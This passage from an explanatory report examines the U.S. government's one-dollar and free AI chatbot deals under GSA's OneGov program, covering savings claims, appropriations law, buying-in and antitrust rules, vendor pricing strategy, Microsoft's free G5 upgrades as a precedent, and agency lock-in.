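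All of these are well below $1.4 billion, and the row that comes closest to a real saving is the lowest. The one-in-ten figure could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. But GSA's figure would be right at the old price only if agencies had bought two subscriptions for every employee, and there is no sign that they planned to.

A subscription that an agency would never have bought at $191 can still be useful to the person who gets it. If it was worth $50 to the agency, the agency gained $50. Across a million people that benefit may be large, but it doesn't free any money in the budget. GSA's own account of the program fits this kind of benefit better than it fits "savings." Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said the AI deals began because agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. Agencies trying out a technology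 have mostly not been paying for it already, so a discount wouldn't reduce their spending.

OneGov's page for buyers promises savings of 70 to 90 percent "on tools your agency already uses". If an agency does already use a tool, the savings are much more solid, because it can compare the new bill with the old one. By GSA's figures, though, everything in OneGov apart from AI accounts for only about $280 million in savings, a sixth of the total.

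The meaning of "savings" is even less clear in the metered deals. Anthropic estimates that its new discount will save the government $1 billion, again without giving a method. The estimate is in effect a sales forecast, because a 40 percent discount saves $1 billion only if buyers use $2.5 billion worth of Claude at list price, for which they would pay $1.5 billion. Over 27 months, that spending would average about $670 million a year across federal, state and local governments, for a product that federal agencies had been getting for a dollar.

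With OpenAI's 50 percent discount, agencies also spend a dollar for each dollar saved, so GSA's savings total will keep growing as long as agencies' AI bills do. The usage data that OpenAI must now provide would let GSA publish a better measure, such as what agencies paid and how many employees used the product in a given month.

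## Whether a free or one-dollar sale is lawful

Federal law sets no minimum price for software. A one-dollar sale is almost certainly lawful, and a free one probably is too if the agency and the company put it in a written contract. Most of the doubt comes from rules that protect Congress's control over spending. An agency that could rely on gifts could do things Congress had declined to pay for, and the giver might later ask for money or favors.

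The 2025 offers of ChatGPT Enterprise at one dollar per agency and Microsoft's Copilot free for the first year are good examples to examine. No court appears to have ruled on whether either is lawful. The relevant law comes mostly from GAO, which issues decisions on how agencies may use their funds, and from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which writes legal opinions for the executive branch.

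### The ban on voluntary services

The Antideficiency Act bars the government from accepting voluntary services (31 U.S.C. 1342, *Limitation on voluntary services*, 2011). Read literally, the ban would rule out any free product that counts as a service, except in emergencies that threaten life or property.

The government's lawyers have not taken the ban on voluntary service literally for more than a century. In a 1913 opinion about employing a retired Army officer to run an Indian school, Attorney General Wickersham distinguished "voluntary" from "gratuitous" service. Voluntary service is work done for the government without any agreement, which leaves the person free to demand payment afterwards. Gratuitous service is work that both sides have agreed will be free. Wickersham reasoned that Congress was trying to prevent unexpected demands for payment, so the ban covers only voluntary service.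 The Office of Legal Counsel's *Appointment of Uncompensated Special Attorneys Under 28 U.S.C. § 515* (2012) still relies on this reading, and so does GAO.

When someone works for the government unpaid, the Office of Legal Counsel asks whether they have a regular appointment to an official position and whether the law lets that position go unpaid. GAO also requires a written agreement, made before the work starts, in which the person says they expect no payment and waives any future claim to it. In GAO's *Department of the Treasury--Acceptance of Voluntary Services* (2014), the Treasury had used four unpaid people for between four and fourteen months, three of them to write daily briefings on European financial markets. The Treasury argued that all four had given "binding oral waivers" of pay, but GAO still found a violation.

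These rules concern people appointed to federal office, so they don't fit a software company very well. GAO has a separate rule for companies, which it first applied in 1928. A service that a company provides free under a formal contract is not "voluntary", because the contract already settles what each side owes.

The ChatGPT deal passes easily because the agency paid the full price of its order and Carahsoft did not bill later for extra users. The one-dollar price also does not violate section 1341, which bars spending beyond an appropriation. The Copilot deal passes if the order lists the price as zero. An informal free trial is risky if a manager tells staff to sign up and nobody writes down that the government will owe nothing. The company's online terms might cover this, but the employee who clicks "accept" usually has no authority to bind the government.

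In 2012 the Office of Legal Counsel approved a plan involving about 42 unpaid lawyers, but it declined to say whether its answer would change if an agency sought free services on a much larger scale. That reservation was about volunteers, and it is hard to see why it should apply to software under contract. Critics could still cite it against OneGov, which is certainly larger than the 2012 plan. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, making them available to about 3.4 million people, a GSA official said in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

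### Gifts to an agency and gifts to its staff

The best authority against a free offer is GAO's *Gifts of Goods and Services to the Government* (2002), which states that agencies may not keep free goods or services for their own use, even from a willing donor, unless a statute lets that particular agency do so. This two-page letter is informal because it answers a member of the public, and GAO can issue decisions on appropriations law only to agency heads and certain finance officials. But the rule it cites goes back to 1937.

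Some agencies have such a statute. The Department of Defense's *Ethics Counselor's Deskbook* (2024) lists several for the military, including one for general gift funds and another for contributions to defense programs. If a free chatbot counted as a gift, the same government-wide offer could be lawful at some agencies but not others.

Whether a free or one-dollar sale counts as a gift depends on what the company gets in return. GAO defines a gift as a transfer of property "without any consideration", where consideration is what each side gives up in a bargain. GAO has interpreted consideration broadly. In 1984, it held that free exhibition space the Federal Communications Commission had accepted at a trade show was not a gift, because the commission's exhibit drew in paying visitors for the organizers.

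GAO's *Contribution of Telecommunications Services to the D.C. Courts* (2001) dealt with a case closer to a technology company's offer. Verizon had agreed to provide the courts with $1.53 million of services and equipment as part of a settlement over its telephone rates. GAO thought this was arguably an exchange rather than a gift, since Verizon got its rate plan approved. GAO did not have to decide which it was, because Congress had given the courts power to accept gifts.

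GAO's definition of a gift requires that the giver get nothing in return. A dollar is consideration, so the ChatGPT deal falls outside that definition. It is a sale at a large discount, even though a critic could say that the dollar is a token payment and the rest of the product's value is a gift.

Microsoft's free year of Copilot is a harder case. If it comes with an order for paid Microsoft software, the agency has paid for a bundle, and a contracting officer would probably defend it that way. If an agency took a chatbot by itself, paid nothing and promised nothing, the transaction would look a lot like a gift. Microsoft's earlier free security upgrades for agencies raise the same question. The trade-show decision helps Microsoft somewhat, because the benefit there was also commercial. But the trade-show organizers benefited from the exhibit itself, while a software company can only hope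 that the agency will buy something next year.

Gifts to employees come under different rules. An official may not accept a gift from a company that does business with the official's agency or wants to, and a discount counts as a gift under these rules. The Department of Defense notes an exclusion for anything the government secures under a contract, so an analyst who uses ChatGPT through an agency account has not accepted a personal gift. The handbook warns agencies, however, against buying things simply to avoid the gift rules. If OpenAI gave the analyst a free private subscription because of the job, the employee rules would apply regardless of what the agency had bought. Discounts open to all government personnel are also excluded, so a company could offer every federal worker a cheaper private account.

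### Adding to an appropriation

An agency may not enlarge its budget from outside sources, which lawyers call "augmentation", without permission from Congress. The main statute behind the rule, 31 U.S.C. 3302(b), requires an official who receives money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury unless another law says otherwise.

GAO has usually applied the rule against supplementing appropriations to money, and has judged free services under the ban on voluntary services. According to a 1955 GAO letter about the Commerce Department, GAO held in 1940 that officials could not accept cash donations to supplement an appropriation, but did not object to free help from a private research agency under a cooperative agreement.

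A later case shows how much this distinction allows. GSA had been paying real estate brokers to find office space for the government, and proposed letting them collect commissions from landlords instead, as brokers normally do. Although this would free GSA's money for other uses, which the rule seems meant to prevent, GAO's *General Services Administration* (2003) approved the plan because GSA would receive services and no cash.

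Both AI offers are acceptable under this reasoning because money moves only from the agency to the seller. An agency that received a cash rebate would normally have to send it to the Treasury. Amazon's OneGov credits probably avoid this requirement because they only reduce the agency's bill.

The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledges exceptions to the distinction between money and services. In 1983, for example, it advised that a presidential commission on organized crime must pay fair value for office space, equipment and secretarial help. A more recent decision, summarized in GAO's *2024 Appropriations Law Forum* (2024), cleared the Social Security Administration's inspector general of augmentation because the office had not accepted uncompensated services. This implies that accepting them might have counted as augmentation.

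The strongest argument against the cheap AI deals is based on the rule's purpose. At the old price of $191 per user, ChatGPT for a department of 100,000 people would cost $19.1 million a year. A department that buys it for a dollar gets a large program that Congress never voted to fund. Bloomberg Government's *If Big Law Works on Trump’s Tariffs, Congress Should Pay For It* (2025) makes a similar argument about law firms that reportedly gave the Commerce Department free legal services under settlements with the Trump administration. The commentary argues that even if the work is technically legal, legislators should worry about its effect on their authority.

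That is a good reason for Congress to pay attention, but it doesn't make a discount unlawful. Every discount lets an agency do more than its budget would cover at list price, and agencies are supposed to seek discounts. Anyone who argues that a 99 percent discount is illegal augmentation would also need to explain why Anthropic's current 40 percent discount is not.

### GAO's decisions on no-cost contracts

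GAO has repeatedly let agencies sign contracts under which they pay nothing. In the 1928 case, a stenography company recorded the Federal Trade Commission's proceedings and gave the agency free transcripts in return for the exclusive right to sell copies to the public. The brokers in GSA's plan got the right to represent the government and earned commissions from landlords. GAO reviewed this arrangement again in *General Services Administration and Real Estate Brokers' Commissions* (2004) and found that brokers commonly offer the services GSA wanted. Under the arrangement in GAO's *No-Cost Contracts for Event Planning Services* (2007), a company would organize agency conferences and keep the fees that attendees and exhibitors paid.

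Under the 2007 opinion, such a contract must set the government's liability at zero, and the company must have no expectation of payment from the government. If the landlords or conference visitors fail to pay, the company bears the loss. A contract that meets these conditions violates neither the ban on voluntary services nor the rule against augmentation.

All three companies received something from the agency that they could use to earn income from other people. A company that gives an agency a chatbot usually has no such outside income and hopes the agency itself will pay later. This is the weakest point in the legal case for a free offer. GAO calls the term "no cost contract" a misnomer, because a valid contract requires each side to promise the other a substantial benefit. An agency could meet this requirement by agreeing to supply usage data or by buying another product in the same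 order. A company's hope of a future sale is probably not enough, because the agency has promised nothing. Without a contract, the free product again looks like a voluntary service or a gift.

The simplest way to avoid the legal problem with a free sale is for the government to pay a dollar. That may be one reason five AI companies charged something when they could have charged nothing. OpenAI described the access as coming at "essentially no cost".

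Paying the dollar also brings a chatbot purchase under the pricing rules of the FAR, which applies only to purchases made with appropriated funds. GSA's *No-cost contracting guidance for conference, meeting, event and trade show planning services* therefore concludes that the FAR does not apply to no-cost procurements. The Competition in Contracting Act still covers civilian agencies' no-cost procurements, but not the military's. GSA wrote the guidance for event planning, but the reasoning is not specific to events, so a completely free chatbot, ordered separately, might be exempt from the FAR's pricing rules. Copilot falls between the two cases because GSA allows an agency to combine free and paid work in one order.

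Even when a no-cost contract is lawful, GAO advises agencies to weigh the value of what they receive against what they give the company, look for conflicts of interest and choose the company through an open process. GAO expressly declined to say whether the arrangements were wise.

### Whether a price can be too low

One dollar is enough to form a contract, because courts generally check that the parties made a bargain without judging how good it was. Both parties to the ChatGPT order also had obligations beyond exchanging a dollar for access. Carahsoft had to provide the subscription until the end of the term, and the agency had to follow the conditions of use.

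The next objection is that a dollar is not a "fair and reasonable" price. In its protests, Ask Sage compared the one-dollar price with the $20 to $35 per user per month that commercial AI platforms typically charge (Bell 2025, *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*). At those rates, an agency of 1,000 people would pay $240,000 to $420,000 a year. The FAR's preference for commercial products is based on the assumption that a competitive market has tested the price, but no business could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for all its staff for a dollar.

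This shows that the price was unusual, but it doesn't make it unlawful, because the officer checks only that the government isn't overpaying. Agencies can separately check whether a fixed-price offer is too low, known as price realism, if their request for offers said they would. That check is meant to catch companies that have misunderstood the work or will run out of money halfway through. Neither was a serious worry with ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI was already running for commercial customers. GAO has also long held that a below-cost offer is not improper in itself.

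### What the FAR says about buying-in

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.501-1 Definition* (2026) defines "buying-in" as making an offer below expected costs while planning to recover the difference later. The company can do this by raising the contract's price after award, for example through unnecessary or overpriced changes, or by winning follow-on contracts at artificially high prices.

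The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.501 Buying-in* (2026) does not ban buying-in, though it appears under the heading "Other Improper Business Practices". A contracting blog makes the same point in the title of its post *Buying-in is Risky but Not Prohibited by FAR* (2015). Under the rule, the contracting officer must take appropriate action to keep the contractor from recovering its losses through later charges. The rule also warns that buying-in may reduce competition or lead to poor performance.

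Jessica Tillipman, who runs procurement law studies at George Washington University, is the most prominent critic to connect this rule to OneGov. In comments reported by FedScoop, she pointed to the FAR's warning about below-cost entry prices and argued that the government had already lost its leverage because of the steep discounts. Her criticism is about how GSA bargained, so it can be right even if every order was legal.

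Whether the ChatGPT deal meets the definition is less clear. One dollar was surely below OpenAI's expected cost of serving a large agency, since every answer uses computing power, and OpenAI presumably hoped for paid business afterwards. But the definition requires an expectation of artificially high prices, and the follow-on deal discounts tokens by 50 percent. A critic would have to show that OpenAI's list price was already inflated, or that the company had planned in 2025 to charge captive agencies more than the product was worth.

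The officer's duty covers only follow-on contracts "subject to cost analysis", in which the officer examines the seller's own costs. Officers buying commercial software normally compare prices without seeing the maker's costs, so they would struggle to tell whether a later price included the previous year's losses.

The better complaint is that GSA failed to get a price commitment beyond the first year. Under the rule in force when the first one-dollar deals began, officers were also supposed to seek a price commitment covering as much of the program as practical, such as through options with fixed prices. OpenAI's public terms contained no fixed price for a second year. GSA could reply that a fair second-year price was hard to set because nobody yet knew how much agencies would use the product. But even a ceiling would have helped, and the government had the most bargaining power before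 anyone had started using ChatGPT.

The rewrite of the FAR kept the buying-in rule. A comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring shows that the headings for both the definition of buying-in and the general rule remain. The FAR Council posted its new Part 3 on September 11, 2025, according to *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025), about a month after GSA announced the OpenAI deal. Agencies switched to the new text at different times. The Department of Commerce (2025), for example, moved its effective date from December 15, 2025 to January 15, 2026. The first one-dollar orders therefore came under the old wording.

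### Why an antitrust claim would be hard to win

A rival could sue the AI company for predatory pricing under the Sherman Act, an antitrust law that forbids monopolizing a market or attempting to. Predatory pricing means selling at a loss to drive out competitors and then charging more. Under the Supreme Court's Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson (1993), the rival must prove that the price was below an appropriate measure of cost and that the company had a dangerous probability of recovering its losses later by charging more than the competitive price.

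The rival would have a decent chance of showing that the price is below cost. Many courts look at the cost of serving additional customers, and one dollar doesn't cover a year of computing for a department.

The claim would probably fail on whether the seller could recover its losses. Five companies made nearly the same offer within a few months, and none of them has left the market. If OpenAI tried to charge agencies a monopoly price today, the agencies could order Gemini instead, which is available for 47 cents until the end of February 2027. The companies might try to recover their losses by all raising prices through unspoken coordination, but in Brooke Group the Court thought this was very unlikely to work for a handful of cigarette makers.

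The rival's best answer would be that agencies get locked in. An agency that has built its work around one chatbot may accept a higher price even though it could buy another, and waiting for security approval makes switching even slower. The rival would then ask the court to treat AI for federal agencies as a separate market. The AI company would reply that the market is business AI in general, of which federal agencies are a small part. To win, the rival would need evidence that agencies can't switch, and the metered deals are too new to have produced much.

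A small seller such as Ask Sage might well have lost sales to the one-dollar offers, but it would also have to show that they harmed competition, because antitrust law protects competition rather than individual competitors. That could be hard to show, since customers usually benefit when a large company cuts its price.

### Questions that remain undecided

By early December 2026 no published court ruling, GAO decision or Justice Department opinion appears to have settled any of these points:

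- whether the hope of later sales is enough to support a contract for a product that costs the agency nothing
- whether an AI model counts as a service or as property, which matters most for something like Meta's Llama, a file that an agency downloads and runs itself (the ban on voluntary services does not cover property, and GSA's guidance records no GAO decision on a no-cost contract for it)
- whether a one-dollar price for a whole agency is "fair and reasonable" for a commercial product
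- whether any of the OneGov offers was buying-in, and what an officer would have to do about it at renewal

A bid protest is a poor way to get answers, as Ask Sage found. GAO also gives legal opinions to members of Congress, and its 2007 opinion on conference planning began with a letter from Senator Barbara Mikulski. A senator could ask the same way whether an agency may accept a free chatbot.

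## Why AI companies sell to government below cost

The usual explanation for selling a chatbot at a loss is "land and expand". A company wins a customer with a low price, waits until the customer's staff rely on the product, and then charges more or sells the customer other products. This is not necessarily sinister, and whether it is profitable depends on a few numbers.

### The seller's calculation

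A first-year loss is worth taking if

L < r × D × m

- L is the loss per user in the first year.
- r is the chance that the customer stays when the cheap period ends.
- m is the yearly profit per user after that.
- D converts several years of later profit into today's money. For two paying years and a discount rate of 10 percent, it is 0.91 + 0.83, or about 1.74.

Two paying years is roughly the length of OpenAI's current agreement. The AI companies don't publish what a government user costs them, so suppose it is $60 a year per active user. If the agency later pays $150 a year for that user, the company makes a profit of $90 a year. With a 60 percent chance of keeping the customer, the right-hand side is about $94, so the company gains about $34 after subtracting the $60 cost. The table gives the result per active user for other values.

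| Later price per year | 30% chance of staying | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | −$39 | −$18 | +$2 |
| $150 | −$13 | +$34 | +$81 |
| $200 | +$13 | +$86 | +$159 |

For comparison, OpenAI's standard license fee is $180 a year, though under the new deal agencies pay for use instead.

A higher price drives customers away. To raise both the price and the chance that a customer stays, the seller has to improve the product or make leaving harder.

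AI companies could make such generous offers partly because idle accounts cost them almost nothing. Measured against the old price, the discount on ChatGPT for a department of 100,000 people is $19.1 million, but OpenAI spends only $600,000 on computing if a tenth of the staff use it, and $4.2 million if 70 percent do.

With metered billing afterwards, idle accounts bring in no revenue later either, so they don't change whether each active user is worth having. They matter once the company has fixed costs, such as training staff and passing security reviews. Suppose these come to $1 million for the department. At $34 per active user, the company loses about $660,000 if 10 percent of the staff use the product and gains about $1.4 million if 70 percent do. It breaks even at about 30 percent. The company therefore wants heavy use even while it is losing money on those users.

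Per-user billing changes this because it lets the company charge for idle accounts too. In August 2026 the reseller Carahsoft was telling Gemini's government customers that they would have to renew at a per-user price, FedScoop reported. A competent agency would cut the number of accounts before renewing. If an agency renewed all 100,000 accounts at $150 each and only a tenth of its staff used the service, it would pay $15 million for something that cost $600,000 to run.

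### Whether the buyer loses

The textbook model of switching costs adds rival sellers. Suppose every company spends $60 a year to serve a user, and moving to a competitor would cost the agency another $60 per user in retraining and disruption. In the second year, the existing supplier can charge just under $120, since switching to a rival that charges $60 would cost the agency $120. The companies know this in advance, so they compete for the customer by cutting the first-year price to zero. Over two years the agency pays about $120 per user, which is what the supplier spends to serve that user.

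In this version, a nearly free first year does the buyer no harm. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, accepts that result for the simplest models but argues things usually go worse. In most theoretical models, switching costs raise companies' profits because each company concentrates on its existing customers instead of competing for its rivals', though he concedes there is little convincing evidence from real markets. He adds that low prices followed by high ones also distort what people buy. When a printer is cheap and its ink is expensive, for example, the buyer gets too much printer and then prints too little.

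The first-year price also has a floor of zero. If switching cost the agency $150 per user, the textbook first-year price would be minus $90, but AI companies don't pay agencies to take chatbots. They can offer free training and extra features instead, though an agency may value these at much less than they cost the company.

Klemperer expects low prices followed by high ones to be most common where a seller negotiates with each customer individually, or sells separate follow-on products to customers who are already committed. Follow-on products are the bigger worry for the government. OneGov reduces the risk from individual negotiation, because if OpenAI has to offer everyone the same discount, it can't easily charge a dependent department more than a new one. OpenAI also has a reason to keep prices low while it still has millions of state and local employees to win over.

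### Other motives and the evidence for them

The best-supported motive besides later profit is matching rivals. With encouragement from GSA (2025), Anthropic matched OpenAI's one-dollar price within six days, and Google, xAI and Perplexity then each undercut the one before. The difference between 47 cents and 42 is too small to matter for revenue. Constellation Research's *LLMs on sale* attributed the first offers to "headline risk" and the race to gain users at any cost. Once one company was charging almost nothing, a rival that held out for $191 per user risked losing agencies as customers for years.

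The explanation that companies discount chat accounts to sell other products later is almost as well supported, because those products are on the price list. Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov* includes paid extras, and OpenAI sells access to its API and its coding tool, Codex, separately. According to Will, Google announced a preview of AI agents for government services in October 2026 while keeping Gemini itself at 47 cents. An agent that works through hundreds of documents by itself can use far more tokens than an employee asking a few questions, so even a modest number of agents could bring in more revenue than the chat accounts.

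OpenAI's cybersecurity products follow the same pattern. Under OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), every verified government body is approved for Daybreak Blue, a service for cyber defenders, at half price. For advanced work, such as testing whether a flaw can be exploited, defenders can request access to Daybreak Red at the standard commercial price.

Built In's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* compares the strategy to that of Palantir, a data analysis company that started with small government pilots and later won large defense and intelligence contracts. The comparison is reasonable, although a pilot also lets the buyer test whether the product works.

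A large government user base helps AI companies advertise. OpenAI invites agencies to join "over 1 million public sector professionals" who use its products. Its September 2026 announcement, also aimed at state and local governments, described work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. However, Constellation Research expected large companies such as Walmart to ask for lower prices after seeing what the government paid.

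There is less evidence that the companies cut prices to gain security authorizations. OpenAI now has a version of ChatGPT authorized at FedRAMP's Moderate level, and agencies can use its API and Codex through Amazon's government cloud for more sensitive work. But OpenAI was already seeking authorization seven months before the one-dollar deal. It seems more likely that the low price and the security work were both part of a plan to sell to government than that one was the reason for the other.

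Winning the government's goodwill is the hardest motive to test. In 2025 OpenAI presented its offer as delivering on "a core pillar" of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but a company would write that whether it wanted favor from regulators or just a friendly press release. Anthropic's own one-dollar offer did not keep it out of a legal battle with the Pentagon, which was under way by October 2026, as Wilkinson noted, though its relations with civilian agencies seemed good.

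The companies' own explanations are mostly about public service. OpenAI wrote that federal workers would spend less time on paperwork and that public servants should help shape how AI is used. A year later, a spokesperson told FedScoop that OneGov had "helped jump-start partnerships across dozens of federal organizations" and that the company was working with agencies to expand their use. That comes close to describing a land-and-expand strategy, but without any mention of selling at a loss. When asked about their plans in August 2026, Anthropic did not respond and Google sent links to examples of Gemini's use.

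Another possible motive is data. Before these deals, Eyre warned in *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement* that AI contractors might use government data to improve their products and gain an advantage over competitors. OpenAI promises not to train its models on business customers' inputs or outputs, including those from ChatGPT Enterprise, and in 2025 it said the same safeguards would apply to federal use. This seems to rule out training data as a reason for OpenAI's price, but the company could still learn which agencies use the product most, which is useful to a sales team.

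### Microsoft's free security upgrades

Federal buyers have tended to stay with suppliers they know. Greenstein (1993) found that agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s were likely to return to their existing vendor, even after accounting for other reasons the two might suit each other. The best-documented recent case is Microsoft's 2021 offer of free security upgrades. ProPublica reconstructed it from interviews with eight former Microsoft employees who worked on the offer, most of them speaking anonymously.

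In late 2020 investigators discovered the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers stole data from federal agencies, partly by exploiting a flaw in a Microsoft product. Members of Congress then criticized Microsoft for reserving its advanced security tools for its most expensive government license, the G5. Many federal employees had the G3, and the G5's retail price was nearly 60 percent higher. Microsoft's salespeople had been trying for years to get agencies to upgrade.

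The Biden administration wanted Microsoft to include its G5 security tools in the licenses that agencies already had. An executive told ProPublica that Microsoft would not consider giving the tools away permanently. At a White House summit in August 2021, chief executive Satya Nadella instead pledged $150 million in technical services. Agencies could have the tools free for up to a year, and Microsoft consultants would install them.

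Microsoft agreed in writing that it would not be paid for the consultants it provided, but it treated the software as a "100% discount" on existing contracts.

The consultants worked inside the agencies, set up the tools and trained staff. Former salespeople said this was meant to make the upgrades "sticky". A Microsoft vice president asked his team to forecast which defense customers would pay for the G5 after the free period. Salespeople advised agencies to drop rival security products, saying the G5 made them redundant. They also expected the upgrades to increase use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which charges by usage.

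According to the former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military services, went on to pay for the G5 when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson who now works for a competitor, Trellix, said many civilian agencies did too. At retail prices, an agency that had been paying $100 for G3 licenses would now pay almost $160 for the G5. ProPublica puts Microsoft's resulting sales in the billions of dollars, without giving an exact total. Trellix and another security company, Proofpoint, told ProPublica that they had lost federal business.

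Microsoft replied that its "sole goal" was to meet an urgent request from the administration while foreign hackers were attacking agencies. Steve Faehl, who leads security for its federal business, said agencies had no obligation to buy and could have used other vendors. He argued that agencies kept the upgrades because the products worked well, and that competitors "should look inward". He also said the White House had reviewed the offer for antitrust problems. Tim Wu, the adviser involved, denied approving anything, and Microsoft then withdrew the claim and called the conversation informal.

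Faehl has a point about quality. A high renewal rate doesn't prove lock-in, because customers also renew products they think are good. The Defense Department said it had tested several vendors' products, though it would not name them. The SolarWinds hack may also have led agencies to decide that the G5 was worth its price.

But there is direct evidence that switching costs mattered later. In a follow-up, ProPublica described a 2024 document from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs IT for the military. Much as in the textbook model, the agency was placing a $5.2 million order with Microsoft without competition because changing providers "would result in additional time, effort, costs, and performance impacts".

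Microsoft then based another free offer on the upgrade. Its *Accelerating AI adoption for the US government* (2025) describes a free year of Copilot for people who already had the G5, of whom there were by then millions.

### What agencies now pay Microsoft

Microsoft pitched the free consulting to the Department of Veterans Affairs in 2022. In April 2025, the department signed a five-year Microsoft agreement worth $4.65 billion, or about $930 million a year (OrangeSlices AI, *Veterans Affairs inks 5-year $4.7B Microsoft Enterprise Agreement*). In May 2026, the Defense Department announced its own Microsoft agreement, worth about $9.7 billion over five years (Department of War, *Modernizing the Arsenal of Freedom*).

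These sums are far larger than the free upgrades alone could explain. The Defense Department's agreement covers office software, cloud subscriptions and programs that run on its own computers, and it mostly replaces existing spending. The department expects to save $422 million a year by combining its purchases, according to FOX 29's *Pentagon awards Microsoft $9.7B contract to cut costs*. So a large enough buyer can still get a discount even if it depends on the seller.

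Both agreements went to a reseller, Dell, after a competition. Quartz (2026) reported that Veterans Affairs had two bidders and that the Defense Department compared bids with GSA's catalogue prices. But both agreements were for Microsoft products. This kind of competition can reduce a reseller's markup while putting little pressure on the maker to lower its price.

### Restrictive licenses and the move to the cloud

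A supplier can also use license terms to make leaving expensive. Federal agencies encountered this when they moved their software from their own computers to rented cloud services. GAO (2024) examined six agencies and found that restrictive licenses had affected all but the Office of Personnel Management, generally by raising the cost of cloud services or limiting the choice of provider.

The same audit found that four vendors made three agencies buy new licenses to use software in the cloud that the agencies already had on their own machines, FedScoop reported. Two vendors charged extra when agencies ran their software on another company's cloud. Three agencies said a vendor had required or encouraged them to use its own cloud, according to MeriTalk. GAO told all six agencies to put someone in charge of the problem and improve their guidance, and all but the Justice Department agreed. A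 year earlier, GAO had found that the Defense Department's guidance did not fully address the problem either.

These restrictions are a particular risk when one company sells both the AI and the cloud it runs on. Google's 47-cent offer comes with a discount on Google's cloud services, and Microsoft sells Copilot alongside Azure. OpenAI and Anthropic have less scope to impose them because agencies can reach their models through other companies' clouds.

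In April 2026 ProPublica compared the cheap AI offers with Microsoft's G5 upgrades and warned agencies to "be wary of freebies". The warning is fair, but agencies should find it easier to leave a chatbot than the G5. Security tools run throughout an agency's network, whereas an employee can open a different chatbot in another browser tab, and several AI companies made similar offers at once. Leaving could become harder once agencies build their own software and agents around one company's model. The sellers' costs also differ, since an extra software license costs Microsoft almost nothing, while AI companies pay for computing every time someone uses their product.

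### A free offer that few agencies took up

In early 2021, a few months before the White House summit, Microsoft announced a free one-year trial for federal customers of Advanced Audit, a tool for detecting and investigating attacks. Fewer agencies took it up than Microsoft had hoped, which Faehl called a "lesson learned". Sondhi explained that agencies won't necessarily use a free product, because installing software and retraining staff is a hassle. Microsoft therefore included consultants in its next offer.

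Advanced Audit's zero price did not lead to widespread dependence, but only because few agencies started using the product. There seems to be no well-documented case of a federal agency that used a free product widely and then dropped it when it had to start paying.

The AI companies appear to have understood this from the start, since several of their cheap offers came with training or technical help.

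## What happens when the promotional price ends

When a one-dollar offer ends, the agency loses access to the product as well as the discount. Carahsoft told buyers of Claude that "offer and access expire" on the same day. To keep Claude or ChatGPT, an agency has to place a new order at the metered price. Otherwise, it can move its staff to another product or withdraw the tool without replacing it.

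The more work an agency would lose by leaving its vendor, the less free it is to choose when the promotional price ends. That potential loss grows during the discounted year without anyone planning it.

### How an agency comes to depend on a chatbot

Dependence usually starts with individual employees. An analyst saves useful chats, uploads reference documents to a project and refines a prompt until it produces a decent briefing. After a few months, the account holds work that the analyst would have to redo elsewhere. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who criticized the OneGov discounts, said at a webinar in summer 2026 that she "would weep" if she had to destroy her own Claude account, FedScoop reported.

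Agencies add to this by training their staff. A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) employee said in NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* that the agency had spent a year teaching its reviewers to write prompts, and that the habit was only now catching on.

IT staff then connect the model to the agency's own systems. They build assistants with standing instructions, give the model access to databases and adjust the wording of the instructions until the model returns answers in the right format. Another model may require different wording, so staff have to test everything again if the agency switches.

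Security approval is also tied to a product, so an agency can't quickly switch to a rival chatbot that lacks an authority to operate, however good it is. The problem is worst on classified systems, where any replacement for Claude must pass strict reviews. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, an expert said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

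While the promotional price lasts, an agency has little reason to maintain an alternative. Running an open model such as Llama takes computers and engineers, and their cost is hard to justify when a commercial chatbot costs a dollar. If the engineers leave, the agency also loses the people best able to judge a competing product.

Some of these ties are harder to break than others. Technical lock-in exists when other software or stored data work only with one product. Chat models create much less of it than older software such as Microsoft's security tools, because people type plain English and attach ordinary files. The same prompt works fairly well in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

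Contractual lock-in comes from terms that make leaving expensive, such as minimum spends, long commitments and restrictive cloud licenses. Such lock-in is weaker for ChatGPT and Claude, since an agency can stop using either one and owe nothing further.

Behavioral lock-in means that staff could switch products but would rather not. Tillipman thinks this is the main kind of lock-in that chatbots produce, and that agencies already have it. A rough calculation suggests she is right to take it seriously. If an hour of a federal employee's time costs about $70, losing three hours to a change of chatbot costs the agency about $210 per employee, which is more than a year of ChatGPT at its old price of $191.

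Employees may also keep using a tool after the agency drops it. In a Thomson Reuters study that FedScoop cites, 27 percent of government professionals said they used AI tools their organization had not approved. If an agency ends a popular subscription, employees could put its documents into private accounts.

### Tillipman's protections and GSA's case for cheap trials

In March 2026, six months before the first one-dollar deal ended, Tillipman published a paper on OneGov's pricing. She treats the offers as loss leaders whose low price speeds up adoption and hides what the product will cost over its life. Using resellers' public price data, she argues that prices can rise sharply when a promotion ends and that most renewal terms were not public. She warns that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal."

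Tillipman proposes that, before adopting a product, agencies get a binding price for the period after the promotion. This is the most valuable of her protections and would have been easiest to get in August 2025, when the companies were undercutting one another by pennies. She says agencies should also secure exit rights, meaning the right to leave with their data and with help from the seller, before adoption because they will struggle to get them afterwards. In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (Tillipman 2026), she counts weak exit rights among the real gaps in federal AI buying, though she thinks GSA's proposed remedy overreaches.

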